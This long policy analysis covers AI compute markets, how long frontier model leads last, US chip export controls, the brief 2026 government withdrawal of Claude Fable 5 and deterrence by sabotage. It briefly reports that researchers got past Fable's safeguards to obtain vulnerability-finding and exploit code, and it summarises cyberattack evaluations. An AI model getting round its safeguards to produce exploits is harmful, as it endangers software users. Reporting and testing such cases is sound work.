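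Demand also appears to be growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for supply. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year, which would use up even the fivefold margin for short requests by about mid-2027.

The figures for demand are much less reliable than those for supply. They rely on indirect measures such as the number of tokens Google processes, which doesn't show whether a large or small model processed them. They also describe what people would buy at current prices. If prices rise, some users will switch to smaller models, which are improving so quickly that Epoch AI does not expect everyday users to lose access to AI. A lasting shortage would mainly restrict who can use the largest models for long tasks. This would matter more to Alder when it negotiates its one big contract for battery cells than when it answers routine emails.

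The supply of AI chips is growing. In June, JPMorgan forecast that shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. Growth would slow from 61% in 2026 to 43% in 2027, although newer chips also do more work each. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad may free some capacity for others. In November, EconoTimes reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said chip makers were projecting more chips than OpenAI expected to use.

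Compute will most likely alternate between shortage and glut, because buyers order chips years ahead on uncertain forecasts and the chips arrive whether or not the forecasts were right. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* describes one such swing in China, where rents for Nvidia's H100 dropped sharply in 2024 after an earlier scarcity. A small renter can survive these swings by waiting for a glut. A latecomer trying to reach the frontier has less time, because its rivals may keep expanding while it waits.

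### Telling a shortage from exclusion

Rents for computing power could fall because there are enough chips for everyone or because small firms have given up trying to meet the terms, so rents alone don't show whether newcomers are being shut out. Researchers could find out by asking cloud companies for quotes on behalf of real buyers of different sizes. They would request the same cluster for each buyer, for a month, a year and three years, and record the price, the deposit, the waiting time and any refusal. If the shortage is temporary, deposits and waiting times should shrink as rents fall. If small buyers still face large deposits and refusals a year after rents have fallen, the obstacle is something other than a lack of chips.

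The quotes would have to cover large, tightly connected clusters as well as small groups of chips, since prices in the two markets may be moving in opposite directions. Epoch AI's estimate of developers' shares also needs repeating every year. If OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute rose from under 20% to 40% while rents were falling, cheap chips for small firms would not show that a latecomer could still catch up.

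Contracts on more than 130,000 of CoreWeave's chips expire in 2027 and on about 170,000 more in 2028, and its chief executive says customers are already competing for the chips, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026). Who gets those chips, and how much each customer has to pay in advance, would be better evidence of a latecomer's chances than another month of rental prices.

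## How long does a technical lead last?

If Birch can't get as many chips as Alder, it can wait for a cheaper model that matches the one Alder uses now. Researchers estimate that wait by comparing the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, with the best open-weight or Chinese ones. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. They differ because researchers use different tests and disagree about what counts as catching up.

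### From scores to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model to exceed that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release. No better open-weight model entered the index in the next five weeks, so by 28 May open-weight models' lag had grown to more than six months.

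Epoch AI makes this comparison for every day of a period and averages the results. From January to late May 2026 the average was six months, if an open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader only when it scores higher. Epoch AI's headline figure is four months because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results at random many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of these trials. This rule makes followers look closer to the leaders, since a weaker model wins by luck more often when the scores are noisy. Birch wants a model that is probably as good as Alder's, so it should expect to wait nearer six months than four.

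The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Yet 8 points is only about 5% of the leading score, so a small percentage gap can represent months of progress. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's *AI Index* had found near parity between the top American and Chinese models, with a gap of 2.7%. We cannot tell from that figure alone how long Chinese developers would need to close the gap.

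CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and UK AISI, its British counterpart, have made their own estimates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached.

| Measured by | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
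| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
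| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | General | 177 days |

The same model can appear to match the leading models on one test and fall far behind them on another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the visible parts of websites. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task.

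UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. They had asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

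Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. A follower's model can be dangerous long before it matches the leader's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Whether the gap is growing

Epoch AI found that the average lag for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In cyberattacks, UK AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Neither change is large compared with the effect of choosing a different rule or test.

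The Artificial Analysis index seems to show something more dramatic. The table combines Artificial Analysis's reports, including *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), with figures from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

| Date in 2026 | Tests used | Points between the leader and the best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| January | Old | 4 |
| April | Old | 6 |
| July | Old | 3 |
| 27 October | Old | 3 |
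| 27 October | New | 12 |
| 8 December | New | 18 |

The gap grew from 3 to 12 points in one day, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests. The models had not changed, so nine of the twelve points came from the new tests. The new index bases 60% of the score on private questions or answers, up from 45%, and gives more weight to long tasks that an agent must finish alone. Epoch AI had already warned that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The old index therefore probably made followers look closer to the leaders than they were.

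Followers are also much closer to the leaders in some kinds of work than in others. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. On a set of scientific research tasks, it scored 34% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If AI that does research turns a small lead into a large one, as the first view holds, then research is the most important kind of work for followers to catch up in, and it is where they are furthest behind.

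The gap later widened from 12 to 18 points, which is a real change because the tests stayed the same. In six weeks the best American score rose from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score from 46 to 47, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). But six weeks is a short time, and all three leading American developers had just released new models.

A leader's advantage in points can grow while its lead in time stays the same. If the frontier rises by 3 points a month, a follower four months behind is 12 points behind. If the frontier speeds up to 4.5 points a month, the same four-month lag leaves the follower's model 18 points behind.

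Short trends have misled at least one forecaster. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), by the AI company Doubleword, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's old index and predicted that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka published a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Followers have also lost some of their price advantage. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 42 points at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. Birch would get a better agent for about a fifth of the money by renting the American model, as long as OpenAI was willing to serve Birch.

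Once Birch has a copy of an open-weight model, no supplier can withdraw it. But in October, Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best open-weight model that anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

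### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Suppose an open-weight model appears six months after a closed model of equal quality. If the leader used its model internally for three months before releasing it, and the follower held its own back for one month, the follower was really eight months behind. In general,

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

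Estimates of a technical lead based on public releases are too small whenever leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. Leaders probably do, because a follower needs to release quickly to win customers, while a leader can keep selling its previous model. Epoch AI gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for leading developers to withhold their best models, and says its own estimate may therefore be too low.

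The unreleased model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of 5 September gives an idea of the size of the error. It was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which was still OpenAI's highest-scoring public model in Artificial Analysis's index on 27 October. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.2 Astra until 17 November, so for about ten weeks it was using a model that no public ranking included. Outsiders still don't know whether GPT-6.2 Astra is as good as that model. If Moonshot had no comparable unreleased model, a measured lag of 93 days would really have been more than five months.

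### Whether the firm with the most compute leads

Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's cloud bill in 2024 and 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Yet in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. Google's best model was eight points behind the leader in October.

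So the company with the most chips does not automatically have the best model. But the ranking is much weaker evidence that compute hardly matters, partly because the cloud bills are out of date. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, about 80% of that average, shortly before it released Claude Fable 5.2. Huxiu cites a Center for Technology & Statecraft estimate that the two companies would have equal amounts of compute by the end of 2026.

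Google's total is also misleading because about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google uses some of the rest to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of the total. That would have been a little under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI, but Epoch AI can't tell which had more.

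Part of Claude Fable 5.2's score also comes from using more compute on each answer. It cost $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, the most of any model compared. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, for $10.04 a task, but only 35 at its lowest, for $0.98. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. At about a dollar a task, OpenAI's model therefore scored 20 points higher than Opus 5.5.

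A developer seems to need a great deal of compute to compete for first place, but other factors decide the order among those that have it. The leading companies all have a lot of compute, so its effect is hard to see by comparing them with each other. The Center for Technology & Statecraft estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have at least 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek, whose V4.1 Flash scored 32 in October, when the leader scored 58. The pattern near the top is similar in China, where Huxiu's December ranking puts the start-ups MiniMax and Moonshot ahead of Alibaba and Tencent, which both run large cloud businesses.

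### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

A lead of a few months would be worth far more if the leader could use it to automate AI research. How much more depends on whether research can speed up without extra chips for experiments. Alder's engineers face the same problem on a smaller scale. A thousand agents can propose a thousand new motors, but if Alder has only enough computing power to simulate ten a day, most proposals will wait.

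Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function:

Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)

Y is the speed of research, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. The number a sets how much weight compute has, and r sets how easily labour can replace it. If a = 0.5 and both K and L start at 1, Y also starts at 1. If L then grows without limit while K stays fixed and r is negative, Lʳ shrinks towards zero and Y can never exceed 0.5^(1/r). This ceiling is 0.5⁻² = 4 when r is −0.5, and 0.5⁻⁵ = 32 when r is −0.2. At r = 0 the formula becomes K^0.5 × L^0.5, and Y has no ceiling there or at any positive value of r.

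| Research labour multiplied by | Speed-up if r = −0.5 | If r = −0.2 | If r = 0 | If r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 15 | 100 | 3,200 |
| No limit | 4 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

The four cases differ by a factor of two with ten times the labour, and by a factor of about 800 with 10,000 times. Evidence from a period when laboratories hired people at an ordinary rate is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if they could run millions of AI researchers.

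In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the best-known attempt to estimate r for AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the mix of compute and staff changed with the relative price of the two. If a laboratory buys much more compute whenever compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, compute and staff are probably good substitutes. In their first specification, which counts all research compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r), of about 2.6. That makes r about 0.6, so compute and staff would be good substitutes and there would be no ceiling.

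The second specification, which counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of a frontier model, gives the opposite result. The elasticity was close to zero, which makes r so negative that extra labour alone would barely speed up research.

A hypothetical laboratory shows why the two results differ so much. It starts with 1,000 units of compute, enough for 100 frontier-scale experiments at 10 units each. A few years later it has 10,000 units, but frontier models have grown and each experiment takes 1,000, so it can run only 10. Its measured compute rises tenfold under the first specification but falls to a tenth under the second.

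The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether useful experiments have to be large. Davidson, who doubts that a shortage of compute would stop an acceleration early on, has argued that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and that very capable AI researchers would choose their experiments better than people do. Such AI researchers might also learn more from small models. Sceptics reply that some methods work on small models but fail on large ones, so large tests are still needed. Neither side can settle this with Whitfill and Wu's data, which cover only four developers and almost no AI labour.

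Figures from 2026 do include AI labour. According to Huxiu, OpenAI disclosed that each researcher's agents did 0.5 working days of work per day in May and 5.7 in October. On the teams that train its models, the October figure was 8. In the four weeks to 18 October, each active experimenter ran 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025. At Anthropic, the share of model-development tasks that Claude led under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

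If a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a person's, labour per researcher at OpenAI would have risen from 1.5 to 6.7 days, or about 4.5-fold, in five months. Experiments rose by only 68% over a longer period. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain the difference. Equally, the agents could have spent their time writing code and analysing results, or picked better experiments and needed fewer of them. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly, which may account for some of the 68%. Nobody can work out r from these numbers, because labour and compute both grew and counting experiments doesn't measure progress. OpenAI could find out more by giving some randomly chosen teams extra agents and others extra chips, then comparing how much each group improved its models.

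The value of a head start depends on r. Suppose a leader fully automates its research four months before its rivals, who copy nothing and continue at the old speed. With a ceiling of 4, the leader makes at most 16 months of ordinary progress in that time and gains a year on them. With a ceiling of 32, it could make more than ten years' progress. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI researchers also need chips to run on.

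A low ceiling would weaken the case for a runaway lead but strengthen the case for entrenchment. When r is negative and every laboratory has all the AI labour it can use, Y approaches K × a^(1/r). Research speed is then proportional to the compute available for experiments, so a laboratory with twice as many chips advances twice as fast. If r were zero, doubling the chips for experiments would make research only 41% faster, and a rival with fewer chips could compensate by using more or better AI researchers.

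A leader that pauses its largest training runs may lose little time if its other research continues. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model for at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

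## Can a state use compute to hold back another?

A government that wants its country's lead to last can try to slow its rivals down. The United States has tried to slow China since October 2022 by restricting exports of AI chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains that the United States targets chips because China has advantages in data, manufacturing and skilled people, while compute is one of the few inputs to AI that is both scarce and open to supply-chain controls.

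A rival with fewer chips can train fewer and smaller models and run fewer agents for its firms, laboratories and armed forces. The government that controls the chips can also offer them to other countries on conditions, such as limiting their ties with the rival.

### How far back fewer chips would set a rival

If American compute doubles every nine months, as the world's does, and a rival has 1/m as much, then the rival has what the United States had D months earlier, where

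D = 9 × log₂ m

A rival with half as much compute is nine months behind, and one with a tenth as much is 30 months behind. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much new compute as China since 2022, which would put China about two years behind.

Yet most estimates put Chinese models only months behind. Copying and good engineering have probably made up much of the difference, but they do not give Chinese developers the chips to run the finished model. A country with a seventh of another's chips can run about a seventh as many copies of an equally efficient model. Chip controls should therefore be more reliable at limiting how widely a rival can use AI than at limiting the quality of its best model.

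### Closing one route after another

The first American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. *Breaking the Circuit* (2024), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes how Nvidia then altered both chips so that they exchanged data just slowly enough to be legal. In October 2023 the government closed that loophole, and Nvidia designed three more chips for Chinese customers. The Trump administration later resumed licences for two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the more powerful H200, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*.

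Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025, according to Asia Times, that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre, apparently without breaking any law. Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained models in South-East Asia to use restricted chips.

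A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. The US Commerce Department's export-control office announced it in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the aim as bringing the rules for remote use into line with those for shipping chips. The law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sets out the main changes:

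- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Suppliers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where the government sees a risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the sale.
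- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in all five countries. The rule also relies on data centre operators knowing who their customers are, and a Chinese company could try to rent through an intermediary that hides its owner.

The United States has been less consistent about the terms it offers to friendly countries. A rule from January 2025 let close allies buy chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries, and barred sales to rivals such as China. Companies in the capped countries could get more chips if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict security standards. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the caps an admission that the government could not police every sale. The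 caps were meant to leave fewer surplus chips that might end up in China.

The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025. In March 2026 it invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interprets this as a policy of tightening access to chips while spreading American technology and security standards abroad.

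### How many chips reached China anyway

Smugglers have moved restricted chips through several countries. In February 2025 Singapore arrested three men for illegally selling servers with Nvidia chips, which then went to Malaysia, according to the research institute Pacific Forum. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* reports that in May 2026 American authorities alleged that a Bangkok company had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. The company had ties to Thailand's national AI programme, so a government's support for a buyer did not guarantee where the chips would go.

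Estimates of the total vary, partly because some measure computing power and others count chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who think more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. A million weakened chips can provide far less computing power than a million H100s.

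The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At the average power use of the world's AI chips in January, that much power might run about 2 million H100-equivalents. This is three times Epoch AI's median, although SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of an additional year.

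Senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the number at a hearing on 3 December. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* looks at what the hearing left unanswered. Nvidia would have the best records of its own sales, but it has a strong interest in the outcome. FPRI's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) says Huang found the Chinese market almost impossible to give up, and likens it to Tolkien's One Ring. A basic limit on export controls is that the government needs help from companies that lose sales when the controls work.

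### What the controls have done to China

China has spent heavily on making its own chips, but it still makes few good ones. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites an estimate that the controls limited SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month for one advanced type of chip. SMIC had planned hundreds of thousands. Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* reports that analysts thought fewer than half of the chips were usable, compared with about 90% at the leading foreign firms. If a wafer costs the same to process in both cases, each working chip costs at least 1.8 times as much.

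*The Compute Coalition*, a think-tank paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates China's AI chip production at 1% to 4% of America's in 2025 and forecasts 1% to 2% in 2026. The ranges overlap, but they show no sign that China is catching up in manufacturing.

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with weaker chips. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. According to ICLE, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage communication with other chips. They did this to get around a restriction meant to make large training runs impractical.

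Chinese AI companies found it harder to serve customers. Zhipu had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier daily level after demand overwhelmed its servers, and DeepSeek's service often slows down, according to Asia Society. This fits the expectation that export controls limit how much people can use Chinese models more than they limit the models' quality. It does not prove it, because Anthropic and OpenAI also rationed compute in 2026 and no export control applied to them. A better test would compare how many customers American and Chinese companies turned away at similar prices.

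The main argument against the controls is that they help China build a rival industry. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, points to a $47 billion Chinese chip fund set up in May 2024 and to Beijing's efforts to discourage its companies from buying Nvidia chips. Mueller also says that leading American AI developers support the controls to protect themselves from competition. But China had been subsidising chipmakers since 2014, eight years before the first controls, so the controls probably did more to bring those chipmakers customers than to prompt Beijing's support for them. If Beijing is turning Nvidia chips away, China's chip shortage is also partly its own choice.

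Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that better algorithms, poor enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It recommends controlling several layers at once, including who may run powerful models. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion about chips, which is that the controls have made Chinese AI more expensive and scarcer but have not kept Chinese models from following the leading models within months.

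### A model of where companies build

Holding China back also depends on whether the United States and its allies can power the chips they make. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, not including China. The data centre uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which initially rent for $10 an hour, are in use 70% of the time and need replacing every four years. The model adds up twelve years of income and costs, plus the value of the business at the end, and discounts future money by 6% a year after inflation.

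An American data centre of this kind is worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay reduces that value by $543 million, which is a larger loss than would result from electricity prices doubling ($441 million), losing typical state tax incentives ($338 million) or a 20% tariff on servers ($172 million). Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of offering subsidies. They estimate that going from approval to first operation takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

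The cost of delay comes mostly from the discount rate. If every payment and every cost arrives a year later, the project's value falls by

1 − 1/1.06 = 5.7%

or about $570 million, close to the model's result. A company that discounted at 12% would lose nearly 11%. For a state in a contest, money is also the wrong measure. When the world's compute doubles every nine months, a country that builds everything a year late has only about 40% as much compute as it would have had on time.

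The ranking of countries changes easily. In the basic version, the United Arab Emirates ranks first and the United States second, with a data centre in the Emirates worth 3.5% more than an American one.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| American projects are nine months faster | United States rises to first |
| American projects are a year slower | United States falls to fifth |
| Indian projects are a year faster | India rises from fifth to second |
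| A short war delays Emirati projects by six months and raises costs | Emirates fall to 1.7% below the United States |
| A long war delays them by a year and raises costs further | Emirates fall to sixth, 7.8% below the United States |

Demand matters even more than speed. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a data centre's value, but the model uses the same revenue for every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices for an older generation of chips, they found that most countries were within a 10% band, but prices in South Korea were 23% higher. If that difference lasted for a data centre's whole life, the centre would be worth nearly 40% more, which far outweighs the loss from South Korea's slow construction. The prices cover only some uses of the chips and may not last, so the ranking is much less certain than the general finding that delay is expensive.

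The model also leaves out China, so it can't show whether the United States can hold China back. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make that case separately. China generated well over twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and it has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. America has the chips but is running short of power, and new data centres face growing local opposition. The paper therefore proposes a coalition of democracies that would share sites, electricity and capital. If Chinese chip production rose sharply, America would gain less from controlling chips, and its slow grid connections would become a bigger problem.

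A coalition would also give its members some power over the US government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host data centres to the oil exporters in OPEC, and suggest that a country with even less than 10% of the world's AI infrastructure could do real damage by credibly threatening to take it offline. But the owner of the chips could respond by building the next data centre elsewhere.

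### Leverage in fourteen layers

A state that restricts one input also has to consider which inputs others could withhold from it. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity. Companies based in the United States and China supply elements in most or all of the layers. Japanese companies are active in many layers but supply fewer elements in each, while most European countries specialise in fewer layers.

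Governments overlook many of these elements. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and found that a third of the elements appeared in none of them. Four elements accounted for about a third of all references: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules for hosting data, and datasets. A government with such gaps in its strategy may not know what it could withhold from others or what others could withhold from it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) makes a similar criticism of American policy debates, which concentrate on chips, models and cloud services. The United States is strong in all three, so this focus makes its overall position look better than it is.

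However, the number of positions a country holds does not measure its power. Swiss companies hold several, but a Swiss embargo would probably do less damage than a Dutch one, because the Netherlands has ASML. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, emphasises that one or two suppliers control each of several layers and that buyers have no alternative in the near term. The two accounts are compatible, because many countries contribute to AI but only a few could stop it. China could, because it refines nearly all the world's gallium.

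American controls therefore need other governments' cooperation. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks for lessons in CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet bloc, and questions whether controls on China will be as powerful as their advocates claim. An embargo on lithography machines works only as long as the Dutch government agrees to it. The Dutch also bear part of the cost, since their company loses the sales.

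### Nineteen days without Fable

A government can withdraw a model much faster than it can stop the flow of chips. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later, the American government placed both under export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

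The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, foreigners could already get most of what the order denied them. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government may have worried about what else the same method would unlock.

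Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of compute for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

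Foreign customers learned from the episode that they could lose a frontier model overnight because of a dispute that had nothing to do with them. Chips a customer has already bought keep working after an export ban, but a model that runs on someone else's servers does not. If Birch, the bicycle maker, had been a German firm using Fable to negotiate its yearly contract for battery cells that June, it would have had to switch to a weaker model halfway through.

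A second American supplier would have given only partial protection. Sobhan reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Firms that want protection from one government's decisions need a fallback outside its control, such as an open-weight model running on chips they own. They also need to test the fallback in advance, since an agent that works well with one model may fail with another.

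American companies also had reason to prepare. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had had one in June, Americans could have kept using Fable. With such checks in place, a future order against foreigners would do less harm to the United States, and the government might be more willing to issue one.

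### Threatening to sabotage a runaway leader

States that cannot buy chips or get access to the best models may still be able to stop a state that is ahead in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival build AI capable of dominating it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading states.

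A rival would escalate in steps, first spying on the project, then secretly disrupting its training runs, then openly attacking its computers or power supply, and finally bombing its data centres. This prospect should deter the leader from trying to break away. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making the arrangement more stable by agreeing on these steps in advance, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

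Small leads make the threat more serious. Destroying half of a leader's compute would set it back about nine months by the formula for D, if it could rebuild at the usual pace. That is longer than most estimates of China's lag in models. But the leader would probably have copies of its models and research elsewhere, so its rivals might have to attack again.

Whether the threat deters anyone depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose rivals have a probability d of noticing a breakaway in time, and their attack then succeeds with probability s. Success is worth 1 to the leader, holding back is worth 0, and a successful attack costs it k. The leader goes ahead if

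1 − ds > ds × k

If d and s are both 0.9, a loss of about a quarter of the prize is enough to deter the leader. If both are 0.5, the loss has to be three times the prize. The leader is harder to deter if it fears that a rival will pull ahead while it holds back.

Detection is a weak point because AI research produces nothing as visible as a nuclear test. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem took only days and used a model the public had never seen. A rival might have learned of it from a spy inside the company, but not from satellite images. Even a rival with perfect information would have to decide when to act. AI is taking over research gradually, and it is unclear how much of a laboratory's work it must do before another government should feel threatened enough to attack. A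 government that waits for certainty may be too late, but acting early may start a war over a project that would have come to nothing.

The risk of escalation makes the threat hard to believe. Data centres are vulnerable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and the data centres were in third countries. A Chinese missile strike on Texas, or an American one on Inner Mongolia, could lead to nuclear war. A state would take that risk only if it thought losing the race would be nearly as bad. This is the same commitment problem that can cause preventive wars, so a threat meant to keep the peace could give the weaker side a reason to attack.

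Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software bug, the leader loses time without learning that anyone objected. Sabotage works as a warning only if the leader recognises it, and then the leader may retaliate.

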